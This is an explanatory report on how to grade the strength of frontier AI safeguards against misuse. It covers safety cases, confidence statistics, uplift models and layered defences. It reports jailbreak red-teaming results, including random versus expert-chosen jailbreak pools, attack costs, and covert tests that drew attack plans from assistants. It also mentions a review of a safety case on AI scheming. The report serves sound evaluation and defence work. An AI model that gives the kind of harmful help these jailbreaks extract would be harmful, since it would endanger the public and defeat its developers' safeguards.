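# Grading How Strongly a Safeguard Mitigates a Frontier AI Risk

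## What it means to say a safeguard mitigates a risk

A safeguard is a measure meant to make a harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, use several at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (models that screen what users ask and what the system answers), check customers' identities, close the accounts of people who keep probing, and pay outsiders who report weaknesses. A safeguard addresses a hazard, which is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as an untrained person getting sustained help with a biological weapon. The risk from a hazard depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and a safeguard mitigates the risk if it lowers either.

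Developers need safeguards more than they used to because their models have begun to cross the developers' own thresholds for high-risk capability. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports large differences in safeguard quality between companies and between risk domains. Some safeguards held up well in its tests, while jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse) defeated others quickly and cheaply. Two developers can therefore both legitimately write that their safeguards keep a risk low, but mean quite different things by it.

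### Safety cases

A developer can justify such a statement with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The broader term, assurance case, also covers other properties such as security. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to provide assurance by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that following rules did not make companies think through how their own systems could fail.

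Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, such as a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's case persuades them otherwise. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but critics object that they give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work.

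*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a safety case as a statement that is true or false, evidence as a record of facts that people can trust, and an argument as the reasoning that connects them. A safety case is usually shaped like a tree, with a top claim that rests on subclaims, and evidence at the bottom.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build such a tree for a hypothetical assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above some threshold. Three subclaims support it:

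- The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
- The risk along that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will in fact stay in place and keep working.

Test results support the subclaim about the pathway only if testers tried the kinds of request that real novices would make, against safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones. The testers must also be more competent than the novices on average, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it does in use.

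Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, split the use of evidence into two steps. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking assurance cases, and several groups have since applied it to AI. The evidence first supports a claim about something measured, such as that the classifier stopped the attacks testers sent. A second step leads from there to a claim about something useful, such as that the classifier will stop attacks by real users. The second step is easy to overlook because the same test report seems to support both claims. Bloomfield and Rushby also attach to a step of reasoning a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. For the step from tests to real users, one sideclaim is that the test attacks resemble what real attackers will try.

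### Lacking an ability and containing it

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards contain that ability. Buhl and colleagues sketched the first kind of argument, called an inability argument, for the systems of 2024. A developer can no longer make it once capability tests show that the model would give real help without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume this situation from the start. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where the developer of a model with dangerous capabilities must turn to red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards as an adversary would.

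Evaluators who claim that a model is unable to do something may have failed to draw out everything it can do. A claim of containment can be true at release and false a month later, even if the model has not changed, because somebody has published a new jailbreak. Containment also depends on people outside the company, who adapt to the safeguards they encounter. Google DeepMind adds that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to estimate the overall risk from that difficulty.

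### A running example

The following example is invented, figures included. A developer offers the public an assistant that could, without safeguards, help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer claims that a classifier, together with account bans, stops an untrained person from getting sustained help with such a weapon. It offers this evidence:

- Testers ran 3,000 test attacks, and none got through.
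- An expert red team spent 400 hours attacking the system and found one reliable bypass, which the developer has since fixed.
- The developer monitored use of the assistant for four months and confirmed no misuse.

This is a claim of containment. The conclusion many readers would draw from the list, that the safeguard works, is not yet specific enough to grade.

### What a claim must specify before anyone can grade it

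To say that a safeguard mitigates a risk, a developer first has to specify the attacker. "An untrained person" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much time or money the person has. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they only count efforts of more than two weeks as attempts. A classifier that stops this novice might hardly delay a state laboratory. If the harm would come from an accident, the developer has to specify the failure instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise advise developers to begin by writing down the safeguards' requirements, the threat actors and the assumptions.

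How much a safeguard mitigates a risk also depends on the baseline. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk if the developer never releases the assistant, if it releases the assistant without safeguards, and if it releases the assistant with them. The safeguards' effect is the difference in risk between releasing the assistant without them and with them. To find how much risk the release adds, one compares the assistant with safeguards to no release at all. A safeguard can remove most of a very large added risk and still leave people in more danger than before the release.

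Baselines also change, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes OpenAI's policy on this point. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the baseline risk in the world may rise, and OpenAI's safeguards can then reduce the total risk by less. The same classifier could therefore receive a different grade because of a competitor's release.

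The version and the setting matter because a developer deploys a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems, each with its own filters, data and users, and that their risks differ. Systems also change quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found vulnerabilities, so the system in use is never quite the one the red team attacked. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) warn in *Assurance 2.0* that good results on an earlier version may provide no evidence about the current one if the part that changed is the part the test was meant to check. In the running example, the developer fixed a bypass, so if the 3,000 test attacks came before the fix, they tested a different system.

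Finally, the claim must state the time period it covers. Clymer and colleagues forecast risk one month ahead. They say the month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time the developer actually needs to notice and correct a problem.

Leaving these things out makes a claim harder to assess. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined a published argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the bare model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research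 teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also asked what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, because it relied on the model lacking some abilities that the developer was working to improve. This was an inability case, but a containment claim with the same gaps would be no easier to assess.

With its gaps filled, the claim in the running example could read: "Over the next six months, on the current version of the public assistant, the classifier and the account bans will cut the number of untrained people with less than $30,000 who get sustained help with a biological weapon to under a tenth of what it would be without these safeguards." This claim is specific enough to argue about, though it may be false and the evidence may fall far short of supporting it.

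### Effectiveness and confidence

"Under a tenth" is a statement of effectiveness, which is how much the safeguard reduces a stated risk against a stated attacker, compared with a stated baseline. Confidence is a separate matter of how strongly anyone is justified in believing that statement.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecaster to distinguish a forecast from the confidence it deserves. The forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow, and one in twenty of their past predictions of sun was wrong. If past performance is a guide to future performance, the forecast deserves 95% confidence. That figure describes the process that produced the forecast, not the weather, and it would apply equally to a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. A safety case is a forecast that a system will be adequately safe in use, and the problem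 is to work out how much confidence that forecast deserves. The analogy makes AI developers' position look somewhat better than it is, because a forecaster finds out every evening whether the forecast was right and builds up a record of hundreds of days, while no developer has hundreds of comparable safety cases with known outcomes.

Testing sometimes gives a confidence figure without a record of this kind. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a software system that survives 4,602 test demands without failing, which lets an assessor claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. The same calculation applies to the 3,000 attacks in the running example. A classifier that misses one attack in a thousand has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of stopping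 all 3,000. The clean result therefore supports a miss rate below one in a thousand with about 95% confidence.

One in a thousand is only one of the claims that those tests support. The calculation gives a different confidence for every miss rate a developer might choose to claim:

| Claimed miss rate | Confidence from 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| below 1 in 650 | 99% |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
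| below 1 in 4,300 | 50% |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

The evidence is the same in every row. From it, a developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence, so a decision-maker learns very little from either the miss rate or the confidence figure alone.

All these figures assume, as Bishop and colleagues state, that the testers recognise every failure and that they draw test cases with the same probabilities as real use. The second assumption is hard to believe when the users are attackers, who search for whatever the tests missed. If the 3,000 attacks came before the fix, they missed a reliable bypass that experts later found. The 95% accounts only for chance in the sampling of test cases, so it has to be lowered to reflect doubt about the assumptions, usually by expert judgement.

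### Trading a strong claim for a firm one

The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s illustrates this trade. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The plant also had a simpler secondary system built in hardware, so engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant. They found that one software failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could claim more reliability for the hardware. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

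Weakening the claim was legitimate because somebody had checked that the plant could tolerate the weaker one. Without that check, a developer could always gain confidence by claiming less, until meeting the claim would protect nobody. Even at Sizewell, the participants never said how confident they were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same reasoning using Safety Integrity Levels, an industrial scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). An assessor who is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 might, with some further modelling and assumptions, become 99% confident that it is better than level 2. The decision being made determines which claim is more useful.

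### A probability in the claim and a probability about the claim

Suppose a slide in a board meeting reads "bioweapon safeguard: 95%". This could mean that the safeguard stops 95% of attacks, or that the safety team is 95% sure it stops nearly all of them. The first would be alarming if attackers can try again.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the two uses of probability internal and external. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the top claim, such as "the system fails less than once in a thousand demands", and the subclaims and evidence contain the probabilities that support it. In an external assessment, the claim is unconditional, such as "the system is correct", and the probability is the assessor's degree of belief that it is true. They stress that this belief is a subjective judgement, preferably one that assessors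 reach together by an orderly method. Measurements can inform it, but it is not a measured frequency. When a decision requires an explicit probability of failure, they recommend stating it in the claim and justifying it in the argument.

A claim about a safeguard can include a probability and also be stated with a level of confidence. The probability can cover chance in the world, such as which attacks people will happen to try, while the confidence level covers the assessor's ignorance, such as whether the tests were any good. In "a miss rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence", the miss rate is the probability and 95% is the confidence level.

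Barrett and colleagues also mention an indirect method, in which a developer shows that it followed an engineering standard and takes the probability from that standard. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that set how much rigour a given risk requires, but frontier AI developers have none and must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

A decision-maker may still want one number for the chance that the safeguard fails next time. Barrett and colleagues write it as a function of the claimed safety and the confidence in the argument, and leave the function open. Bishop and colleagues work out the worst case. Let an assessor believe with confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is below y, and decline to say anything more. The most pessimistic reading puts the failure probability right at y if the claim is true, and at 1, certain failure, if it is false.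 The overall probability of failure is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

With 95% confidence in a miss rate below one in a thousand, x is 0.05 and y is 0.001, and the bound is about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong, so claiming a miss rate ten times lower at the same confidence would barely change the bound. To get the bound down to one in a thousand, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in a miss rate below one in 10,000.

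This is harsher than most assessors would think reasonable, but the worst-case figure falls quickly with experience, because a safeguard that always fails cannot have a run of successes. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is initially 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case figure is 0.0105 before any experience and about 0.0006 after 50 demands without a failure. The demands must again be typical of real use, and somebody must notice every failure. Four months without confirmed misuse does not obviously qualify, since an attacker who got past the classifier may also have got past the people watching for misuse.

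## Measuring how much one safeguard reduces a risk

The claim in the running example is about how many novices get sustained help with a biological weapon. Nobody can count those people, so testers measure something they can observe and use it to argue for the claim. Some measure the share of attacks a safeguard stops, others measure the time or money an attacker needs to get past it, and a few try to estimate the harm it prevents. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

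### The share of attacks blocked

The simplest test is to send a batch of harmful requests and report the percentage that the system refuses. The result depends heavily on how the tester words the requests. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four leading models on 360 plainly worded harmful requests, sending each request to each model ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave real help with one of the requests and Grok 4.5 with 15. Google could truthfully have reported that Gemini blocks more than 99% of harmful requests, yet the same study found ways around Gemini's safeguards for less than $300 each.

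MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety score on a standard test and its score under widely known jailbreaks. A system that already answers harmful requests without a jailbreak can also have a small gap, because its score has little room to fall.

A system can also block a high share of attacks by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused every request would rank first. Both rates can change after release, so a developer who quotes one should say when it was measured. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most scores barely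 moved between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

These scores measure whole systems. To learn what a classifier contributes, a tester has to send the same attacks with the classifier switched off and compare the results. Otherwise, the tester will credit the classifier with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

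Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public red-teaming contests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt. It covers 54 models. Three that the company tested in November 2026 scored as follows:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

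The biological scores support the claim that Gray Swan's attacks broke Gemini 4 Neon about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking of the two OpenAI models is less certain, because a tester would need nearly 30,000 independent attempts on each model to reliably distinguish a rate of 2.9% from one of 3.3%.

A success rate per attempt doesn't account for how many attempts an attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards 25% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 47% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the figures would be 95% and 99.8%, and it would hardly matter to the attacker which model they chose. Account bans reduce the number of attempts, so a developer can greatly improve its bans without changing the rate per attempt. The rate also doesn't distinguish an attacker who gets one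 useful answer from one who gets help with a whole project.

### What a clean test record can show

No attack got through in the running example's 3,000 tests. Let each attack have a chance p of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that all n attacks fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

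For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended that doctors use it to interpret studies in which no patient had a given complication.

For 3,000 attacks this gives the same bound as before, 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the developer would need a miss rate below about 1 in 20,000, and about 58,000 tests with no misses to support it.

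Engineers of industrial protection systems deal with repeated demands by using two separate scales. The international standard IEC 61508 defines the Safety Integrity Levels by bands of failure probability, and the right band depends on how often something calls on the safety function:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
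|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A miss rate of one in a thousand lies on the border between levels 2 and 3 in the middle column. That column is meant for something like an emergency shutdown valve, which may go years before its first real demand. If people attack a public assistant once an hour, the same miss rate produces 10⁻³ failures per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for level 1. The bands also don't show how an engineer could know that software meets them. IEC 61508 requires a calculated failure rate for hardware that breaks at random. For failures that come from design, which include those of software and classifiers, it instead prescribes design and checking practices that become stricter at each level.

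More testing lowers the bound only in proportion to the number of tests. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They showed that an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system run for some period without failing can give only about even odds that it will run for as long again without failing.

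The same reasoning works for attacks. Let the assessor treat every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m attempts also fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With 3,000 clean tests, this calculation gives a 75% chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail and a 50% chance that the next 3,000 do. The chance of at least one break in 1,000 attempts is then 25%. The earlier figure of 63% is higher because it uses the worst miss rate within the 95% bound, while the 25% averages over all miss rates, weighted by how well they fit the tests. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an assessor can claim much more than this only by starting with a strong belief in the software's reliability before testing. They doubted that the other evidence available for software could justify a belief strong enough for aircraft requirements.

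An assessor often has some prior grounds for belief, such as the record of an earlier classifier, but can't honestly draw a whole probability curve over miss rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind Bishop and colleagues' worst-case figures, needs only one statement, such as "I am 50% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000". Applied to the running example's 3,000 clean tests, it gives:

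| Confidence before the tests in a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case chance of a break in the next 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 11% |

The most pessimistic curve that agrees with such a statement puts all of the assessor's doubt on a miss rate between 4 and 7 in 10,000. That rate is low enough that the safeguard could plausibly have passed the tests, but high enough to do damage afterwards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars, using miles driven instead of test attacks. The method's advantage over the rule of three is that it can use an assessor's earlier evidence while stating the prior belief openly, so that a reviewer can dispute it.

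### Attackers who adapt

The calculations above assume that every future attack comes from the same pool the testers used and has the same chance of success. Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 suggests that this assumption describes real attackers poorly. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent a hundred messages would almost certainly have achieved a break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever achieved one. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the successful participants averaged more than 130 breaks each, as one would expect if people reuse attacks that work.

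The *AI Security Leaderboard* team measured directly how much it matters who picks the attacks. It built two pools of jailbreaks from the same mostly public components. For the first pool it combined components at random 1,000 times. For the second, one experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations. The team tried every jailbreak on requests from five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber) and called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of them. To save money it ran each jailbreak on eight requests per domain, then ran those that worked at least half the time on 24 others, and used all 72 requests in a domain only for the survivors. These were the results in July 2026:

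| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,000 |

Random choice produced a universal jailbreak against Grok 6.3% of the time, and expert choice 77% of the time. For Gemini the rates were 1.8% and 46%. An assessor who took the random pool as typical of real attackers would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini, and trying more random jailbreaks would not have corrected the error. The expert did this without adapting to the targets, since both pools were fixed in advance and the team left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers.

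Real attackers learn from every refusal, and once they find an attack that works, they can reuse or publish it. In the running example, the red team's bypass had a close to 100% chance of success on every use, while 3,000 other attacks all failed, so no single miss rate describes both the bypass and the other attacks.

A tester can make the sampling assumption easier to believe by counting campaigns instead of messages. Each trial is then one skilled team with a fixed budget, free to try any approach. The resulting bound is much weaker. Ten failed campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds, and 30 failed campaigns give 9.5%. The running example contains only one campaign, which succeeded.

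### What an attack costs

Measuring the attacker's spending accounts for retries better than a success rate does, because an attacker pays for each failure. The leaderboard's average cost is the amount the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. Its technical report also has a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and then tests the promising ones on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly the price of a query, times the queries per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker goes through before one works. A correction raises this cost if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, since the attacker then has fewer distinct ones to find.

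When none of the N candidates it tried worked, the team used the rule of three, which puts the true success rate at no more than 3/N with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would try N/3 candidates on average, at a cost of about $14,200. The team writes that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but the figure is an average, and if every candidate has the same chance of working, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending it. The figure also applies only to this kind of search, and an attacker may know a better one.

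The leaderboard is good evidence for a coarse ranking. When the team varied the settings of its careful estimate, Grok stayed the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and Claude and GPT remained at the upper limit. The dollar amounts were much less stable than the ranking. The typical cost of breaking Grok ranged from $120 to $925, and the typical cost of breaking Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300.

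Comparisons between domains are weaker still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. But the careful estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. The announcement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, although the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology from either pool. All four models have the same lower limit of $14,200 in biology, so these costs can't rank safeguards against biological weapons, but they clearly separate the models in other domains.

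The dollar figures cover only API charges, which are the fees a developer charges for each query to its model. They leave out the attacker's labour, the cost of replacing banned accounts and the chance of getting caught. A developer that halved its prices would halve the estimated cost of an attack without changing its safeguards. FAR.AI warns that the figures assume an attacker who has its tools and are not market prices. The team didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone. Its automatic graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but they missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders confirmed, so the weaker models probably had more vulnerabilities than were counted.

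The time needed to break a safeguard is a closer measure of labour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes an experienced tester seven hours may take a novice weeks, or no time at all if the novice can buy or download the result. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that US government auditors, in covert tests, got plans for attacks with explosives or on the electrical grid from four assistants in under 12 hours each. This shared upper limit shows that all four could be broken, but not which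 was the hardest to break.

For decades, evaluators of security products have rated how much effort an attack would take separately from how closely they examined the product. Under ITSEC, criteria that France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published in 1991, evaluators rated the strength of a security mechanism as basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism stopped accidental subversion but might fall to a knowledgeable attacker. A medium one held against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. Defeating a high one took expertise, opportunity and resources beyond what was normally practical. A separate scale from E0 to E6 recorded how confident the evaluators were that the product was built correctly, so a mechanism could be rated high even if they had barely examined it.

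The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded ITSEC, have seven assurance levels for the depth of the examination. Evaluators using version 3.1 rate the effort behind an attack by adding points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment:

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|
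| 0–9 | basic | no rating |
| 10–13 | enhanced-basic | basic potential |
| 14–19 | moderate | enhanced-basic potential |
| 20–24 | high | moderate potential |
| 25 or more | beyond high | high potential |

The two scales are no longer fully independent, because each assurance level includes a minimum search for vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can still ask for a harder search without moving to a higher assurance level, and smart card makers have often combined assurance level 4 with the most demanding search.

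Points like these would account for expertise, which a dollar figure for API use leaves out. They also depend on how one describes the attack. Suppose the red team in the running example needed all of its 400 hours to find the bypass, using public information and ordinary computers. If one expert worked on it for ten weeks, the attack scores 10 points for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 16, or moderate. If five experts with the same background did it in two weeks, it scores 2 for time and 6 for expertise, totaling 8, or basic, and the product gets no rating. If somebody then publishes the bypass and anyone can use it the same day, the score falls to zero. Only the person who discovers a jailbreak has to search for it, so a developer who wants to know how much effort an attack takes for later users has to measure something other than the search.

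### Expected harm

Success rates and costs don't show how many people a safeguard would deter or what those people would otherwise have done. Clymer and colleagues try to fill this gap with an "uplift model", which converts a red team's effort into an estimate of yearly harm.

The red team receives a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Graders mark each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Constant account bans would interrupt this work and make the results erratic, so the main test doesn't enforce them. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get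 around the identity checks. The developer then combines the plots into one curve, E(r), the total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests.

Threat experts supply the rest. They estimate the number of serious attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D), how long would-be attackers persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time spent. The expected yearly harm is

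R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the attackers' persistence is distributed. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The published equation for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. The paper's own definitions show this to be a slip.)

The safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an assistant without safeguards. With safeguards, the same novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress:

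p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

The safeguards thus stretch the success curve out in time, and they reduce harm because some people give up first.

Some invented numbers for the running example show how this works. Suppose that evading the safeguards triples the time any given amount of progress takes, that there are 50 attempts a year, and that the chances of success are as follows:

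| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |

The expected number of successful attacks per year is 0.065 with no assistant, 1.1 with an unsafeguarded one and 0.29 with the safeguards. The safeguards remove 74% of the harm the unsafeguarded assistant would do, but the release still makes a successful attack more than four times as likely as before. Most of the remaining harm comes from the few novices who persist for a year, even though the safeguards work well against most novices. Averaging the share of attacks blocked over all users would hide this.

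The percentage doesn't depend on a or D, because both cancel when dividing the harm with safeguards by the harm without them. Those are probably the two hardest inputs to estimate, so a developer can defend a claim about the percentage more easily than a claim about harm in lives or dollars. The percentage still depends on the success curves and on how long people persist, and red-teaming measures neither.

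Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that attempts are independent, which fails if one attacker publishes a jailbreak that others use. Another is that the assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. A third is that safeguards make novices spend longer on their requests but don't change the requests or their order. Under this assumption, novices facing perfect safeguards would spend all their time trying to evade them and make no progress, so releasing the assistant would appear safer than having no assistant. Real novices would eventually go back to books and search engines. A developer can correct for this error by never letting the success curve fall below the one for no assistant.

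The model can also represent a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears after release and the safeguards stop working altogether. The yearly risk takes about three months to cross the developer's threshold, because novices still need time to finish their projects, and the developer has that long to fix the problem or restrict access. The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They don't extend the argument to harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests, since the developer would have no time to react.

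## Several safeguards in series and the failures they share

One safeguard may stop an attack that gets past another. Developers therefore combine the safeguards described earlier with others, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also covers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, the principle that a system with several protections can stay safe even if some of them fail. How much a second safeguard adds depends on how many of the first one's misses it stops.

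### When to multiply miss rates

The chance that two layers both miss an attack is the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate on attacks the first missed. An assessor can use the second layer's overall miss rate instead only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Two independent layers that each miss 1 attack in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000.

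Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of request that neither layer can recognise. This cause alone lets through 1 attack in 1,000. Each layer's other misses occur independently, at a rate of 9 in 1,000, and coincide in about 8 attacks per 100,000. Together the layers miss

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about 1 attack in 925. That is nearly 11 times worse than multiplication predicts. A third layer with the same blind spot would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000.

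Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and often model it with a beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For two layers with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p at 1 in 100, the formula gives:

| β | Attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
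| 20% | 1 in 484 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the miss rates is roughly right only if β is much smaller than p, so layers that miss fewer attacks need to be more independent. In the table, a β of 1% doubles the joint miss rate. If each layer missed only 1 attack in 1,000, the same β would make the joint miss rate 11 times what multiplication predicts.

Engineers have often guessed β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The industry's data handbook had assumed β values of 5–7% for valves, detectors and transmitters. The review suggested 11–20%, so earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment while others had many, so an industry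 average can be badly wrong for a particular site.

### How process safety credits layers

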